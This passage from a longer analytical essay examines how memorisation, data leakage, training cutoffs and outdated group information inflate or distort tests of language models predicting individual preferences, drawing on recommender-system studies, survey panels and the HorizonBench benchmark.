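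Anonymous prompts would protect less against memorisation in a test that asks what a particular person will choose, because the prompt has to describe that person in detail, usually by listing many of their past choices. Few people have watched the same fifty films, so a long list can identify someone almost as well as a user number. The models that He and colleagues tested could hardly ever use such a list to recall the missing film, but a model that had memorised more of the dataset might. A tester can rule this out only by using choices that could not have been in the training data, such as those made after the training cutoff.

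## What a model can still recall when it has no record of the person

Suppose a customer's purchases appear in no training data and a tester asks a model what she will buy next. The model can't recall her choices, but it can still answer without working out anything specific to her. If she has just bought a football, it may name a football shirt because other customers bought shirts after footballs. It may also name whatever sells best. If asked about her opinions, it may give the usual answer in her country.

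A model recalls a person by reproducing that person's own recorded choice. The football shirt comes from a sequence found in many people's records, and the bestseller and the national opinion come from group averages. Predictions from either source count towards *g*, the accuracy of group prediction in the earlier formula for inflated scores.

When preferences change, individual records lose far more accuracy than averages do. If 100 people switch from war films to comedies while 100 others switch from comedies to war films, every stored choice for those 200 people is wrong, but both genres are as popular as before. A model that knows only how popular each genre is will be right as often as before.

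### Whether a stored pattern counts as generalisation

The tendency of football buyers to buy shirts arguably counts as generalisation, because it is a fact about shoppers and not about any one record. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) divides what a model has stored into "unintended memorization", which is information about a specific dataset, and generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data. For example, if a training text gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a model that reproduces the number may be able to do the arithmetic. Likewise, football buyers who appear in no training data will also tend to buy shirts.

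Morris and colleagues measure unintended memorisation by comparing the model with a larger reference model trained on much more data. They count how many fewer bits the model needs than the reference to encode a training example. Suppose the reference assigns a 25% probability to a shirt following a football, which takes 2 bits to encode, and the model assigns 50%, which takes 1 bit. The model then has 1 bit of unintended memorisation. If the model also assigned 25%, it would have none, however often the sequence appeared in its training data.

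Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure memorisation by how much a model's predictions would change if one document were missing from its training data. If thousands of customers bought a shirt after a football, removing one customer's record would make almost no difference, so the sequence would not count as memorised. A sequence that only one customer followed might count, because removing that record could change the predictions much more.

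Storage limits also suggest that models rely heavily on shared patterns. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.05% of the 7 terabytes of text they report as the training data for one such model. A model can still memorise a small file that appears many times in its training data, as GPT-4o did with the MovieLens film list.

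Engineers who build recommenders give the opposite answer. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) defines memorisation as learning which items often occur together and exploiting that correlation, and generalisation as reaching combinations that have rarely or never occurred. One example of memorisation is a rule for people who have installed Netflix and then see the music app Pandora. Such a rule is useless for two apps that have never occurred together, however many people it draws on. In a live test on Google's app store, combining such rules with a component that generalises raised installations by 3.9% over the rules alone.

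Both answers are reasonable. A model that applies other customers' habits to a new customer is generalising in the ordinary sense, because it uses a pattern learned from other cases. But a simple table of counts could do the same, and it would make the same prediction for everyone who had just bought a football. This kind of success therefore gives little support to Saha and Choudhury's view that predicting individuals is the strongest test of generalisation. Testers can avoid much of the dispute by reporting such a table's score.

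### How much of a score comes from familiar sequences

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?*, sorted the test cases in seven datasets by whether memorisation could be enough. They labelled a case as memorisation if anyone in the training data had chosen the correct item directly after the test user's latest one, and as generalisation if a model could infer that step from other sequences. For example, if some people buy a tent and then a lamp, and others buy a lamp and then batteries, a model could link tents to batteries.

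The memorisation cases made up 4.0% to 8.6% of six datasets and 37.4% of the seventh, from the games platform Steam. Ding and colleagues conclude that pure memorisation is of limited use. However, these cases are much easier, so they account for a far larger share of the overall score than of the data. The table shows the share of each type of case multiplied by the average score on it, for SASRec and for TIGER, a recommender that represents each product as a series of codes.

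| Dataset | Familiar sequences, share of cases | Their share of SASRec's score | Their share of TIGER's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 4.2% | 33% | 23% |
| Amazon sports products | 5.1% | 57% | 36% |
| Amazon beauty products | 8.6% | 75% | 55% |
| Steam | 37.4% | 95% | 94% |

A score on Steam therefore reflects almost entirely how well a model predicts familiar sequences. This doesn't prove that the models recalled them, since sequences that people repeat are also easier to predict without recall.

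The distinction also depends on how finely one describes the products. TIGER's codes run from broad to specific, so similar products share their first codes. A certain shirt may never follow a certain football in TIGER's training data, but other sports shirts follow other balls. Ding and colleagues argue that much of TIGER's apparent generalisation between products is memorisation of which codes follow which. When they reduced the number of codes so that more products shared them, performance rose by about 10% on unfamiliar sequences and fell by about 8% on familiar ones.

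They also report that over 99% of test cases match a training sequence on at least the first code, but this is weaker evidence. The 256 possible first codes form only 65,536 ordered pairs, and the datasets contain between about 200,000 and 1.8 million interactions, so nearly every pair is likely to occur somewhere. Matches on two or three codes are more informative.

### One-hop memorisation in a language model

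Kim and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in language models trained to recommend products. A one-hop transition is a step from one item in a person's record to the very next one. One-hop memorisation is a model's tendency to recommend items that directly followed, in the training records, something in the test user's history. They measured it in three steps:

1. For every item in the test user's history, collect all the items that came directly after it in anyone's training record.
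2. Keep the 50 that occur most often, or all of them if there are fewer than 50. This is the candidate set.
3. Calculate what share of the model's top five recommendations is in the candidate set.

They then split the users into two groups. A user is covered if the item they chose next is in their candidate set, and uncovered if it is not. The models had trained on these users' earlier purchases, but not on the purchase they had to predict.

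The team mainly compared TIGER with Qwen-3.5-4B, a 4-billion-weight language model that they trained further to predict the next purchase. They used Amazon records for sports products, toys and beauty products, each with two ways of labelling the items, for six settings in total. In all six, Qwen took more of its recommendations from the candidate set than TIGER did. In five, its relative gain over TIGER was larger for covered users than for uncovered ones. The general pattern remained when the team compared users whose next purchases were similarly popular, so popularity alone doesn't explain it.

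Model size did not explain the reliance on one-hop transitions either. A Qwen model with the same design but random starting weights relied on them much less, at about TIGER's level, so the behaviour seems to be linked to pretraining on general text. One possible reason is that a pretrained model has already learned that football boots go with football socks. It could recommend the socks for that reason alone, and the measure would still count this as one-hop memorisation. The behaviour also occurs outside language models, as SASRec relied on these transitions even more than a smaller Qwen model did.

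Kim and colleagues then gave the language model extra training in listing, for each item, others that people often bought within five steps of it and others with similar descriptions. They measured the effect with Recall@5, the share of users whose next item is among the model's top five recommendations. On sports products, Recall@5 rose by 50% for uncovered users and 17% for covered ones. Averaged over all six settings, the gains were 40% and 16%.

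These are relative gains on low scores. With one of the two labelling methods, overall Recall@5 on sports products rose from 3.4% to 4.1%. Uncovered users probably started much lower than covered ones, so their 50% gain may represent fewer additional correct predictions than it seems. The extra training still relied on stored patterns. Half of it consisted of more purchase patterns from the same records, and results got worse when the team removed the one-hop transitions from those patterns.

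Kim and colleagues show that language models rely on familiar sequences. They say their measure can't tell whether a model recalls specific training examples, which would be memorisation in the strict sense, or has learned recurring patterns. They also caution that one-hop memorisation is not inherently bad, because the transitions are useful for the users they cover.

### National opinions from earlier years

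Language models can also recall what groups of people tend to think, and this information may be out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested this with the World Values Survey, which for decades has asked people around the world about matters such as religion, trust and abortion. The paper covered 40 countries with three or four surveys each, from about 1999 to 2023. It used the answers to ten questions to place each country on a map with two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to an emphasis on tolerance and self-expression.

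Four models estimated what percentage of people would choose each answer. Some prompts named only the country, some named the country and a year, and some named neither. When a prompt named only the country, the models placed that country on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. When the prompt didn't name the country, their estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units away. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The models therefore hold a good deal of information about how countries differ.

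They were worse at representing change, as the table shows. The lag is the time between a country's latest survey and the survey whose results were closest to the model's answer when the prompt gave no year. It is averaged over the 36 countries whose results had changed noticeably. The share of change captured is the median for ten countries whose results moved steadily in one direction, when the prompt gave the year.

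| Model | Countries placed closest to the latest survey | Average lag | Share of change captured | Reversals reproduced, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 years | 45% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 years | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58% | 4.7 years | 68% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% | 4.5 years | 56% | 1 |

The lag is weaker evidence of an outdated picture than it looks. It can't be negative, because there is no survey after a country's latest one to match, so any imprecision produces a lag. A model that matched one of each country's surveys at random would be closest to the latest for about 30% of countries and would lag by about 1.2 surveys on average. Claude's figures, 36% and 0.97 surveys, are not far from that, so its lag may reflect vagueness about time as much as an outdated picture.

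A model can be imprecise about dates and still place a country nearly correctly, because countries differ from each other much more than they change in a decade. Brazil, one of the slower-changing countries, moved about 0.14 units per decade. A perfect description of Brazil from ten years earlier would therefore be closer to the truth than any of the four models' average placements. Claude's answers were on average 0.180 units from the latest survey and 0.184 from the one before it. This also helps explain why *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models match the latest round of surveys best. Daryani and colleagues found the same when they averaged the distances over countries, although for many countries the models' answers were closer to an older survey.

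Naming the year of the latest survey changed the average distance by less than 0.01 units, which is unsurprising, since a prompt without a year already suggests the present. In the predictions for different years, 83% to 92% of countries moved in roughly the right direction, depending on the model. But nearly all the countries had become more secular and more concerned with self-expression, so a model could get most directions right by assuming this trend. To check for this, the researchers shuffled each model's predicted changes between periods. Only Gemini's predictions matched the real changes better in the correct order under every version of the test.

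Six countries had reversed direction. They are a better test because following the trend gives the wrong answer, much as trained associations did in the experiment with flipped labels. The four models had 24 chances in total to reproduce a reversal. Their answers turned sharply at the right survey in seven cases, but moved at least half as far as the real figures in only four of those. Daryani and colleagues note that the weights may still store the missing history in a form that naming a year does not retrieve.

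A larger study, *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding. It uses 10,360 pairs of survey results, each covering the same question in the same country in an earlier and a later year, and tests six models on 72 countries. In 80% to 87% of the pairs where opinion had shifted, both of a model's predictions, one for each year, were closer to the same survey result. Naming a year helped little or not at all on average, although naming the earlier year helped where opinion had shifted most. When no year was named, the models' answers were closest to the newest survey in 46% to 48% of cases, but imprecision would again explain part of this result.

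### Groups and individuals

Neither study is evidence about individuals. The World Values Survey interviews different people each time, so a country's average can change even if nobody changes their mind, because younger people replace older ones. A model that misses Japan's reversal might still detect a change in one Japanese user's tastes if the prompt contains enough of that user's recent choices.

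The studies show that an old average can remain useful for years in a test about individuals. Saha, Khurana and colleagues found that the most common answer was the same in both years in 68.2% of the pairs where opinion had shifted. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common of the four answers. A model that had stored only the 1996 result would predict "very bad" for everyone in 2018. It would be right much less often than before, but no model given only a person's country could do better.

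## Testing on choices made after the training data ends

A model's training data cannot contain choices made after its cutoff, so a tester who uses only those choices can be sure that the model has not memorised the answers, whether or not anyone's preferences have changed. Recommender researchers faced a similar problem before they began using language models, because a recommender must not learn from the choices it will be tested on.

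### Three ways to divide a dataset

Suppose Ana and Ben rate films on the same site. Both tire of war films and switch to comedies, Ana in May and Ben in July.

| | January | March | May | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | War film | War film | Comedy | | |
| Ben | | War film | War film | Comedy | Comedy |

A random split holds out choices without regard to date. If it holds out Ana's choice from March, the training data still contains the comedy she chose in May, so the model learns about her later taste before predicting her earlier choice.

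The leave-one-out method holds out each person's last choice, in this case Ana's from May and Ben's from September. Each person's training choices come before their own test choice, but the training data still includes the comedy Ben chose in July, two months after Ana's test choice. A model can learn from Ben that fans of war films move on to comedies, and use this to predict Ana's choice in May.

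A time split uses one cutoff date for everyone. If the cutoff is 30 June, the model trains on all of Ana's choices and on Ben's two war films, and the tester asks about Ben's choices in July and September. The training data includes no choices made after the cutoff. The model may still learn from Ana's switch, which is fair because it happened before then. But Ana chose nothing after June, so the test doesn't include her.

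Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, tested four recommenders on four datasets with the leave-one-out method. All four recommended items that did not yet exist when the user made the choice being predicted. Training on more future data sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it, and changed the recommenders' ranking, so a tester can't correct for the leak by subtracting a fixed amount. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022) points out that even a simple baseline that always recommends the most popular items uses future data if it counts choices made after the one it is predicting.

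Time splits are still uncommon. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) looked at 75 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on recommenders that use the order of people's choices. Of these, 77.3% used a version of leave-one-out and 16% used a time split. Habit may be part of the reason, since some researchers reuse the split that is customary for a dataset. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) treats this practice as a separate category.

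### How much the split matters

A tester who uses a time split must also decide which of a person's later choices to predict. Gusak and colleagues consider it most realistic to predict every later choice in turn, adding each choice to the person's history before predicting the next. They trained three recommenders with about a hundred combinations of settings each, on eight datasets, and checked how closely the rankings from simpler methods agreed with those from this method.

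| Method | Average rank correlation with the most realistic method |
|---|---|
| Time split, one later choice drawn at random | 0.91 |
| Time split, last choice | 0.83 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.71 |
| Time split, first choice after the date | 0.62 |
| Time split, all later choices pooled | 0.43 |

A correlation of 0.71 on this measure means that leave-one-out orders two versions of a recommender the same way as the realistic method about 86% of the time. The two methods disagree mostly about small differences. When Gusak and colleagues compared only the best version of each recommender, leave-one-out produced nearly the same ranking as the better time splits. A time split does not guarantee a good test either, as the last two rows show.

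They advise against testing the first choice after the split date, because it often follows a long period of inactivity and so is unlike most choices. For a test of changing preferences, however, a long gap is an advantage. In MovieLens-1M, the median gap between a user's last two ratings is 17 seconds, while the median gap between the first rating after the split date and the one before it is about 83 days. Ji and colleagues also found that many users of a larger MovieLens dataset entered all their ratings on a single day. People's taste in films doesn't change in 17 seconds, so holding out such a user's last rating tests whether a model can continue a list.

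Time splits also leave fewer people to test on. When Gusak and colleagues set the cutoff date so that the last tenth of the choices came after it, between 10% and 44% of users remained, depending on the dataset. In MovieLens-1M, 20% remained, or about 1,200 people.

### The model's own training cutoff

All these methods rely on the tester being the first to train the recommender. But a language model may already have memorised part of the dataset, as GPT-4o had with the MovieLens film list. Every rating in MovieLens-1M is more than twenty years old, so both parts of the dataset will be older than the model whatever date the tester splits it at.

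The tested choice therefore has to come after both the end of the history in the prompt and the model's training cutoff. Suppose the prompt lists Ana's choices up to June 2025 and the tester asks which film she chose that September. If the training cutoff is January 2026, the choice comes after the history, but the model may have learned the answer from a review that Ana posted in September. If the cutoff is January 2025 but the prompt includes a comment from November 2025 in which Ana mentions the film, the model can find the answer there.

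Developers sometimes give more than one cutoff date for a model, and testers should use the latest, because a single late document can contain the answer. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* distinguishes the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable from the later date at which its training data ends. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these dates are February 2025 and July 2025. A test built from choices made in April 2025 would look safe by the first date, but the training data could include those choices. Google DeepMind's page on *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but says that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025.

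Asking the model for its cutoff can give the wrong date. The user dmarkin reported on OpenAI's developer forum, in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, that GPT-5.4's built-in instructions state a cutoff of June 2024, 14 months before the official one. A tester can avoid relying on a stated cutoff by recording the model's predictions before asking people for their answers.

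### The income panel

Gao and colleagues, who proposed the equivalent sample size, took dates into account when they applied it in January 2026. They used the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968. In each prompt, they described a person, for example a married 37-year-old engineer in Tennessee with one child and excellent health, and asked the model to answer as that person. The model had to predict the person's hourly wage and whether they owned their home, drank or smoked.

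The researchers trained the comparison algorithms on blocks of the same data and tested each on everyone outside its block. The table gives 95% lower confidence bounds on how many observations the model's prior knowledge is worth.

| Outcome | Language model's error | Equivalent observations, against a random forest | Equivalent observations, against a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeownership | 24% wrong | at least 590 | at least 676 |
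| Drinking | 40% wrong | at least 41 | at least 59 |
| Hourly wage | typically 12.50 dollars | at least 17 | at least 20 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | at least 1 | at least 1 |

The smoking result shows why accuracy alone can mislead. The model was right about 77% of people, but it did no better than an algorithm trained on one person. Such an algorithm predicts that person's answer for everybody, which usually works well because most people don't smoke.

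The protection against memorisation is weaker than it first appears. The paper's introduction refers to open-source models with documented cutoffs, but the main results come from ChatGPT-4, a closed model with a cutoff of April 2023. Two open Llama 3 models appear in an appendix and perform about as well. People gave the answers in 2021, before all of these cutoffs, so the protection depends on the data having been released after them. Gao and colleagues give the release date as October 2024, which matches the archive entry by Friedman, Johnson and colleagues (2024), *Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID)*.

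However, the data may have come out earlier. The survey's manual for that wave, *PSID-2021 Main Interview User Manual* by Beaule, Campbell and colleagues (2023), is dated June 2023 and has "Release 2023" in its title. If the data came out then, the training cutoffs of ChatGPT-4 and the smaller Llama model still fall before the release, but the larger Llama model's cutoff, December 2023, falls after it. Users must register to download the data, which makes it less likely that any of the models trained on it.

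Even with perfect protection, the study would provide little evidence about changing preferences, because its prompts include only a person's other characteristics from the same wave, not their earlier answers. The results therefore measure group prediction and show that its accuracy depends heavily on the question.

### The Dutch panel

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, came closer to a test of individuals. In May 2026 they reported on the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households repeatedly. They gave language models information about a person from before 2023 and asked for that person's later answers. The panel has core questionnaires, which return to the same subjects over the years, such as health, religion and politics, and single-wave questionnaires, which ask about a topic once. This allowed two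 tasks, each with 500 people:

- In the core task, the history came from single-wave questionnaires and the model predicted core answers from 2023.
- In the single-wave task, the history came from core questionnaires and the model predicted single-wave answers from 2023 and 2024.

The table shows how GPT-5.4 did on the core task. The last two rows are alternatives, and both also include the background variables and the written profile.

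| Information about the person | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| None | 47.8% |
| 34 background variables, such as age and income | 50.7% |
| Background variables and a written profile based on past answers | 52.1% |
| Past answers to similarly worded questions | 52.9% |
| Past answers to questions with a similar meaning | 53.1% |

Everything the model learned about a person added only 5.3 points, and past answers accounted for less than half of that. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better, at up to 53.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse. All three models were most accurate on questions that most people answer the same way. Jia and colleagues found that people with unusual answers were the hardest to predict, which fits earlier evidence that models predict groups better than individuals.

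Jia and colleagues call the answers they predicted "post-cutoff", where the cutoff is the date that separates each person's history from the test answers. The models' training cutoffs are later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page lists 31 August 2025, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Flash* page lists January 2025, and the training data for Claude Haiku 4.5 ends in July 2025. The LISS panel aims to archive its data within six months of collection, according to its *FAIR data* page, so the answers from 2023 were probably archived by mid-2024. All three models could have been trained on those answers if they had been public.

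Restricted access to the data guards against this. Researchers must register, accept a user statement, use the data only for non-commercial scientific or policy purposes, and not pass on copies. This makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that individual answers entered any training data. Published results, such as an article reporting what share of Dutch people attend church, could still have been included. A model may have used such results to reach 47.8% without any personal information.

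Predicting one kind of questionnaire from the other makes it harder to copy an answer from the prompt, because the history usually doesn't contain the question the model has to answer. Some copying is still possible because, for example, the background variables include the make-up of the household and some core questions are about family.

The same design makes the test less informative about change. A wrong prediction can't show that the model stuck to a person's outdated answer if the prompt doesn't contain that answer. The study also has no persistence baseline, although earlier rounds of the core questionnaires could have supplied one for many questions. Jia and colleagues did not use the most common human answer as a baseline because calculating it requires the test answers, but they could have taken it from earlier rounds too. Without these comparisons, it is hard to say whether 53.1%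 is good.

### What each protection blocks

A test can use choices made after the training data ends, private data or preferences that have changed, and each protects against a different kind of recall. For example, a model might have to predict that Ana, who used to choose war films, will now choose a comedy.

| Protection | Her new choice, stored in the weights | Her old choices, stored in the weights | Her old choices, listed in the prompt | Habits of similar people |
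|---|---|---|---|---|
| She made the new choice after the training cutoff | Blocked | Still available | Still available | Still available |
| Her records are private | Blocked while they stay private | Blocked if the old records are private too | Still available | Still available |
| Her preference has changed | Still available | Available but wrong | Available but wrong | Wrong only if the group's habits have changed too |

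Testing on choices made after the training data ends is the most reliable way to ensure the model hasn't memorised the new choice, because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a secret. Private data can also keep the old choices out of the model's weights, but it can leak. A tester who sends private histories to a company's model also shares them with that company, and has to trust it not to train on them.

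Old choices become less accurate only when preferences change, not because the test uses a later date or private data. But a changed preference gives no protection if the model has already stored the new choice, so Saha and Choudhury's argument needs to be combined with one of those two protections.

Testing on later choices removes some of the score inflation from memorisation even when preferences are stable, because people don't answer the same question consistently. On Park and colleagues' survey questions, this inconsistency alone would remove about half of the inflation.

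### What dated tests cost

A test built from recent choices stops working when developers release models trained on later data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a training data cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. Only Opus 4.7 could have memorised the answers to a test built from choices made in October 2025, so a tester can't simply compare the two models' scores.

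Choices from February 2026 would be safe to use for both models, but the comparison would still favour the newer one, because its information would be about one month old and the older model's about six. More recent data can improve scores considerably. When Gusak and colleagues retrained a version of SASRec on about two more months of Amazon beauty purchases, its score on later purchases rose from 0.022 to 0.040. They attribute this to shifts in preferences and the additional data, and new products may also have contributed. A newer language model could therefore score higher because its information is fresher, even if it generalises no better.

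Testers also have to keep collecting data, which removes much of the cost saving that made Saha and Choudhury's method attractive. Even a panel that publishes within six months may be too slow if a developer releases a model whose training data ends after the interviews. To be sure that the choices came after the training data ended, testers may have to run their own surveys or get access to a company's unpublished records.

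Waiting longer gives preferences more time to change, but the model may no longer be available. Anthropic promised to keep Claude Haiku 4.5 running only until 15 October 2026, about 15 months after its training data ends. Testers can keep a copy of an open model for as long as they like. With a closed model, they can record its predictions while it is still running and score them later, but then the prompts can't include choices people make in the meantime.

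A model can still answer from memory about choices made after its training data ends if people's preferences are stable. Someone who owned a home in 2019 probably still owned it in 2021, so a model that had stored the earlier answer would usually be right about the later one, even if the tester had checked the dates carefully. The tester could include only people whose answers have really changed, but identifying them takes repeated surveys before and after the change and may leave few people to test.

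## Tests that offer the person's old preference as a wrong answer

A tester who simulates users decides when each preference changes and what replaces it, so there is no need to search for people whose preferences have changed. If the tester then offers the old preference as a wrong answer, a model that relies on outdated information will tend to choose it. *HorizonBench* does this with six months of simulated conversations, and its November 2026 version includes results for 25 models.

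### How HorizonBench works

The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each user's history averages about 4,300 turns of conversation with an AI assistant, or 163,000 tokens. The researchers produced the questions as follows:

1. A program keeps a record of the user's state, which includes their current preferences, such as whether they like emotional support to come as a story or as a plan. It links related preferences, so a change of diet can also affect which restaurants the user likes.
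2. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate based on the researchers' human study. A change affects two to five linked preferences, and the program records the cause and the new values.
3. A short conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences. Later conversations follow the new preferences and sometimes express them.
4. When the user has not expressed a preference for 30 days, the program can write a new message to which the best reply depends on that preference.
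5. A language model writes five replies to the message, each suited to a different preference. One fits the user's current preference. If the preference has changed and the history expresses the old one, another reply fits that.
6. Five language models try to pick the right reply without seeing the full history. The researchers keep the question only if all five fail.

The last step removed more than 90% of the 45,006 candidate questions. Of those left, 59% are about a preference that has changed and 41% about one that has not.

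One question is about Mei Ling Chen, who runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she is upset about a breakup, and the assistant compares her recovery to artisans restoring a temple mural. She likes the imagery and asks the assistant to "keep that vibe next time". Her restaurant has a fire in October, and she receives a national heritage award in November. By then, the program has changed her preferred form of support from storytelling to a step-by-step plan. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply is a three-step plan. One wrong reply is a story about an advocate walking to City Hall, which fits her old preference. The other three offer questions to reflect on, a list of quick tips, and sympathy.

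The example also shows that these answers can be debatable. Someone might want stories after a breakup and a plan before a debate without their preferences having changed. The quick tips seem to suit her request about as well as the plan.

### What 25 models chose

The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the questions right. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the reply that matched the old one 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

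The researchers conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what the user wants now are separate abilities, but the averages are weak evidence for this. A model that only recalled old preferences would score perfectly on unchanged preferences and zero on changed ones. These models got nearly three-quarters of each kind wrong, so most of their errors must have another cause. On the changed questions, they chose the old preference in about 22 of every 100 answers, only about 3 more than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

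The filter explains much of the low accuracy. It keeps questions for which the reply that five models found most natural to the latest message is wrong. A model that makes little use of the history will often choose the same reply and so do worse than chance. This also affects questions about unchanged preferences, and GPT-5 got only 15.4% of those right. When the researchers also included questions that only three or four of the five models had failed, average accuracy rose by about 12 points.

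The tendency to choose outdated answers also depends on which model wrote the conversations. The old preference accounted for 38.2% of errors on questions generated by OpenAI's o3, compared with 25.7% on those generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those generated by Gemini 3 Flash. On the Claude and Gemini questions, which together make up just over half of the benchmark, the 25 models showed hardly any tendency to choose the old preference, but they were still 2.5 to 2.8 points less accurate when the preference had changed.

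The 25% reference is uncertain because models may not be equally likely to choose each wrong reply. The reply based on the old preference came from the simulated user's life, while a language model proposed the other wrong replies to contrast with the right answer. A better reference would be how often models choose the reply based on the old preference when the conversations expressing that preference are left out of the prompt.

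The bias towards the old preference was stronger in other versions of the test. In one, where the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks and the histories were shorter, the old preference accounted for 47.7% of errors. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences grew to 5.7 points, though only 233 of these questions involved a change. The researchers also rewrote the o3 conversations to make all preferences either more or less explicit. Both rewrites raised the share of errors that were outdated answers, from 38.2% to 49.7% with the more explicit wording and to 58.8% with the less explicit wording, so clarity alone can't explain the bias.

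### Two newer models and one added sentence

The researchers also tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which are newer than the 25 models, on 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra got 28.5% right and Gemini 4 Argon got 63.5%. Gemini 4 Argon's score is higher than any of the 25 models achieved on the full benchmark, but the two sets of questions differ.

To test whether the models were missing the evidence because the history was long, the researchers cut each prompt to the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event and any later ones expressing the new preference. This shortened the typical prompt from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user says outright that the preference has changed and what it is now. The last column below divides the remaining errors equally among the other three replies.

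| Model and prompt | Chose the new preference | Chose the old preference | Chose each other reply, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, relevant conversations | 27.0% | 38.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, full history | 63.5% | 19.5% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, relevant conversations | 58.0% | 23.5% | 6.2% |
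| Gemini 4 Argon, change stated | 69.0% | 17.0% | 4.7% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon chose the old preference far more often than any other wrong reply. With the full history, it made up 41% of Astra's errors and 53% of Argon's, compared with 29.2% for the older models. These figures are much better evidence of reliance on outdated information than the averages for the 25 models. They also show that the old preference can account for a larger share of a more accurate model's errors, because that model makes fewer errors of other kinds.

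Removing the irrelevant conversations did not improve accuracy, and GPT-6 Astra chose the old preference more often. The old preference may have been easier to find. Search tools had a similar effect on older models. When ten messages picked by a search tool replaced the full history, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell by about 10 to 12 points, and across five models the share of errors that chose the old preference rose to between 37% and 47%. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than a random selection of the same size would. A message about a diagnosis or a new job shares few words with a request for advice.

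Adding the sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon. The content of the sentence mattered for GPT-6 Astra, since an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox had almost no effect, while a paraphrase that didn't name the new preference raised accuracy by 16.9 points. For Gemini 4 Argon, the irrelevant sentence raised accuracy by 4.6 points and the paraphrase by 6.7. Much of its 11-point gain may therefore have had little to do with learning that the preference had changed.

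GPT-6 Astra still got 51% of the questions wrong after the user had stated the new preference. When given the replies one at a time, it correctly identified which preference 81.6% of them suited. It may have identified the user's new preference and still chosen a reply that seemed to fit the immediate context better.

### Recall or reasonable caution

A model might also choose the old preference because the event gives little reason to think it changed. A user who liked stories in September may well still like them after a fire at her restaurant. In the human study behind the benchmark, fewer than one in five events changed people's preferences by the researchers' measure. A model that predicted similar behaviour from simulated users would usually choose the old preference, and the benchmark would often mark that answer wrong.

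The researchers checked whether people could infer the intended change. For each of 60 questions, three annotators read the user's profile, the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, then chose which of the five preferences described the user after the event. The majority chose the intended preference for 86.7% of questions, and all three did so for 70%. Where the event was the only evidence, the majority chose the intended preference for 83.3% of questions.

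So the events usually point to the intended preference. But the annotators had an easier task than the models, because they knew which event mattered. They were also asked about it straight after reading the old preference, which may have suggested that the preference had changed. Their answers are better evidence of which new preference is most likely after a change than of how readily a model should assume a change.

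GPT-6 Astra's results partly fit the idea of caution. On the 109 questions where the life event was the only sign of the change, it scored 20.2% with the relevant conversations, no better than guessing, and 46.8% with the added sentence. Gemini 4 Argon scored 51.4% without the sentence, so the conversations often contained enough evidence to infer the new preference. On the other 91 questions, the user had later expressed the new preference, but GPT-6 Astra still scored 35.2%. Caution about unstated changes can't explain those errors, or the ones that remained when the user stated the change outright.

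Caution also can't explain the older models' results on unchanged preferences. A model that kept to what the user had said would have got those questions right, but the older models averaged 27.9%. They seem to have had trouble finding the user's preference, or using it to choose a reply, whether or not it had changed.

A test with facts instead of preferences removes the need for inference. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a conflicting lower-numbered one. One version of the prompt contained the latest fact and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated fact. This swap lowered accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) and to 87.8% for Qwen3 (14 billion). In all 50 cases where a right answer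 became wrong, the model gave the outdated fact.

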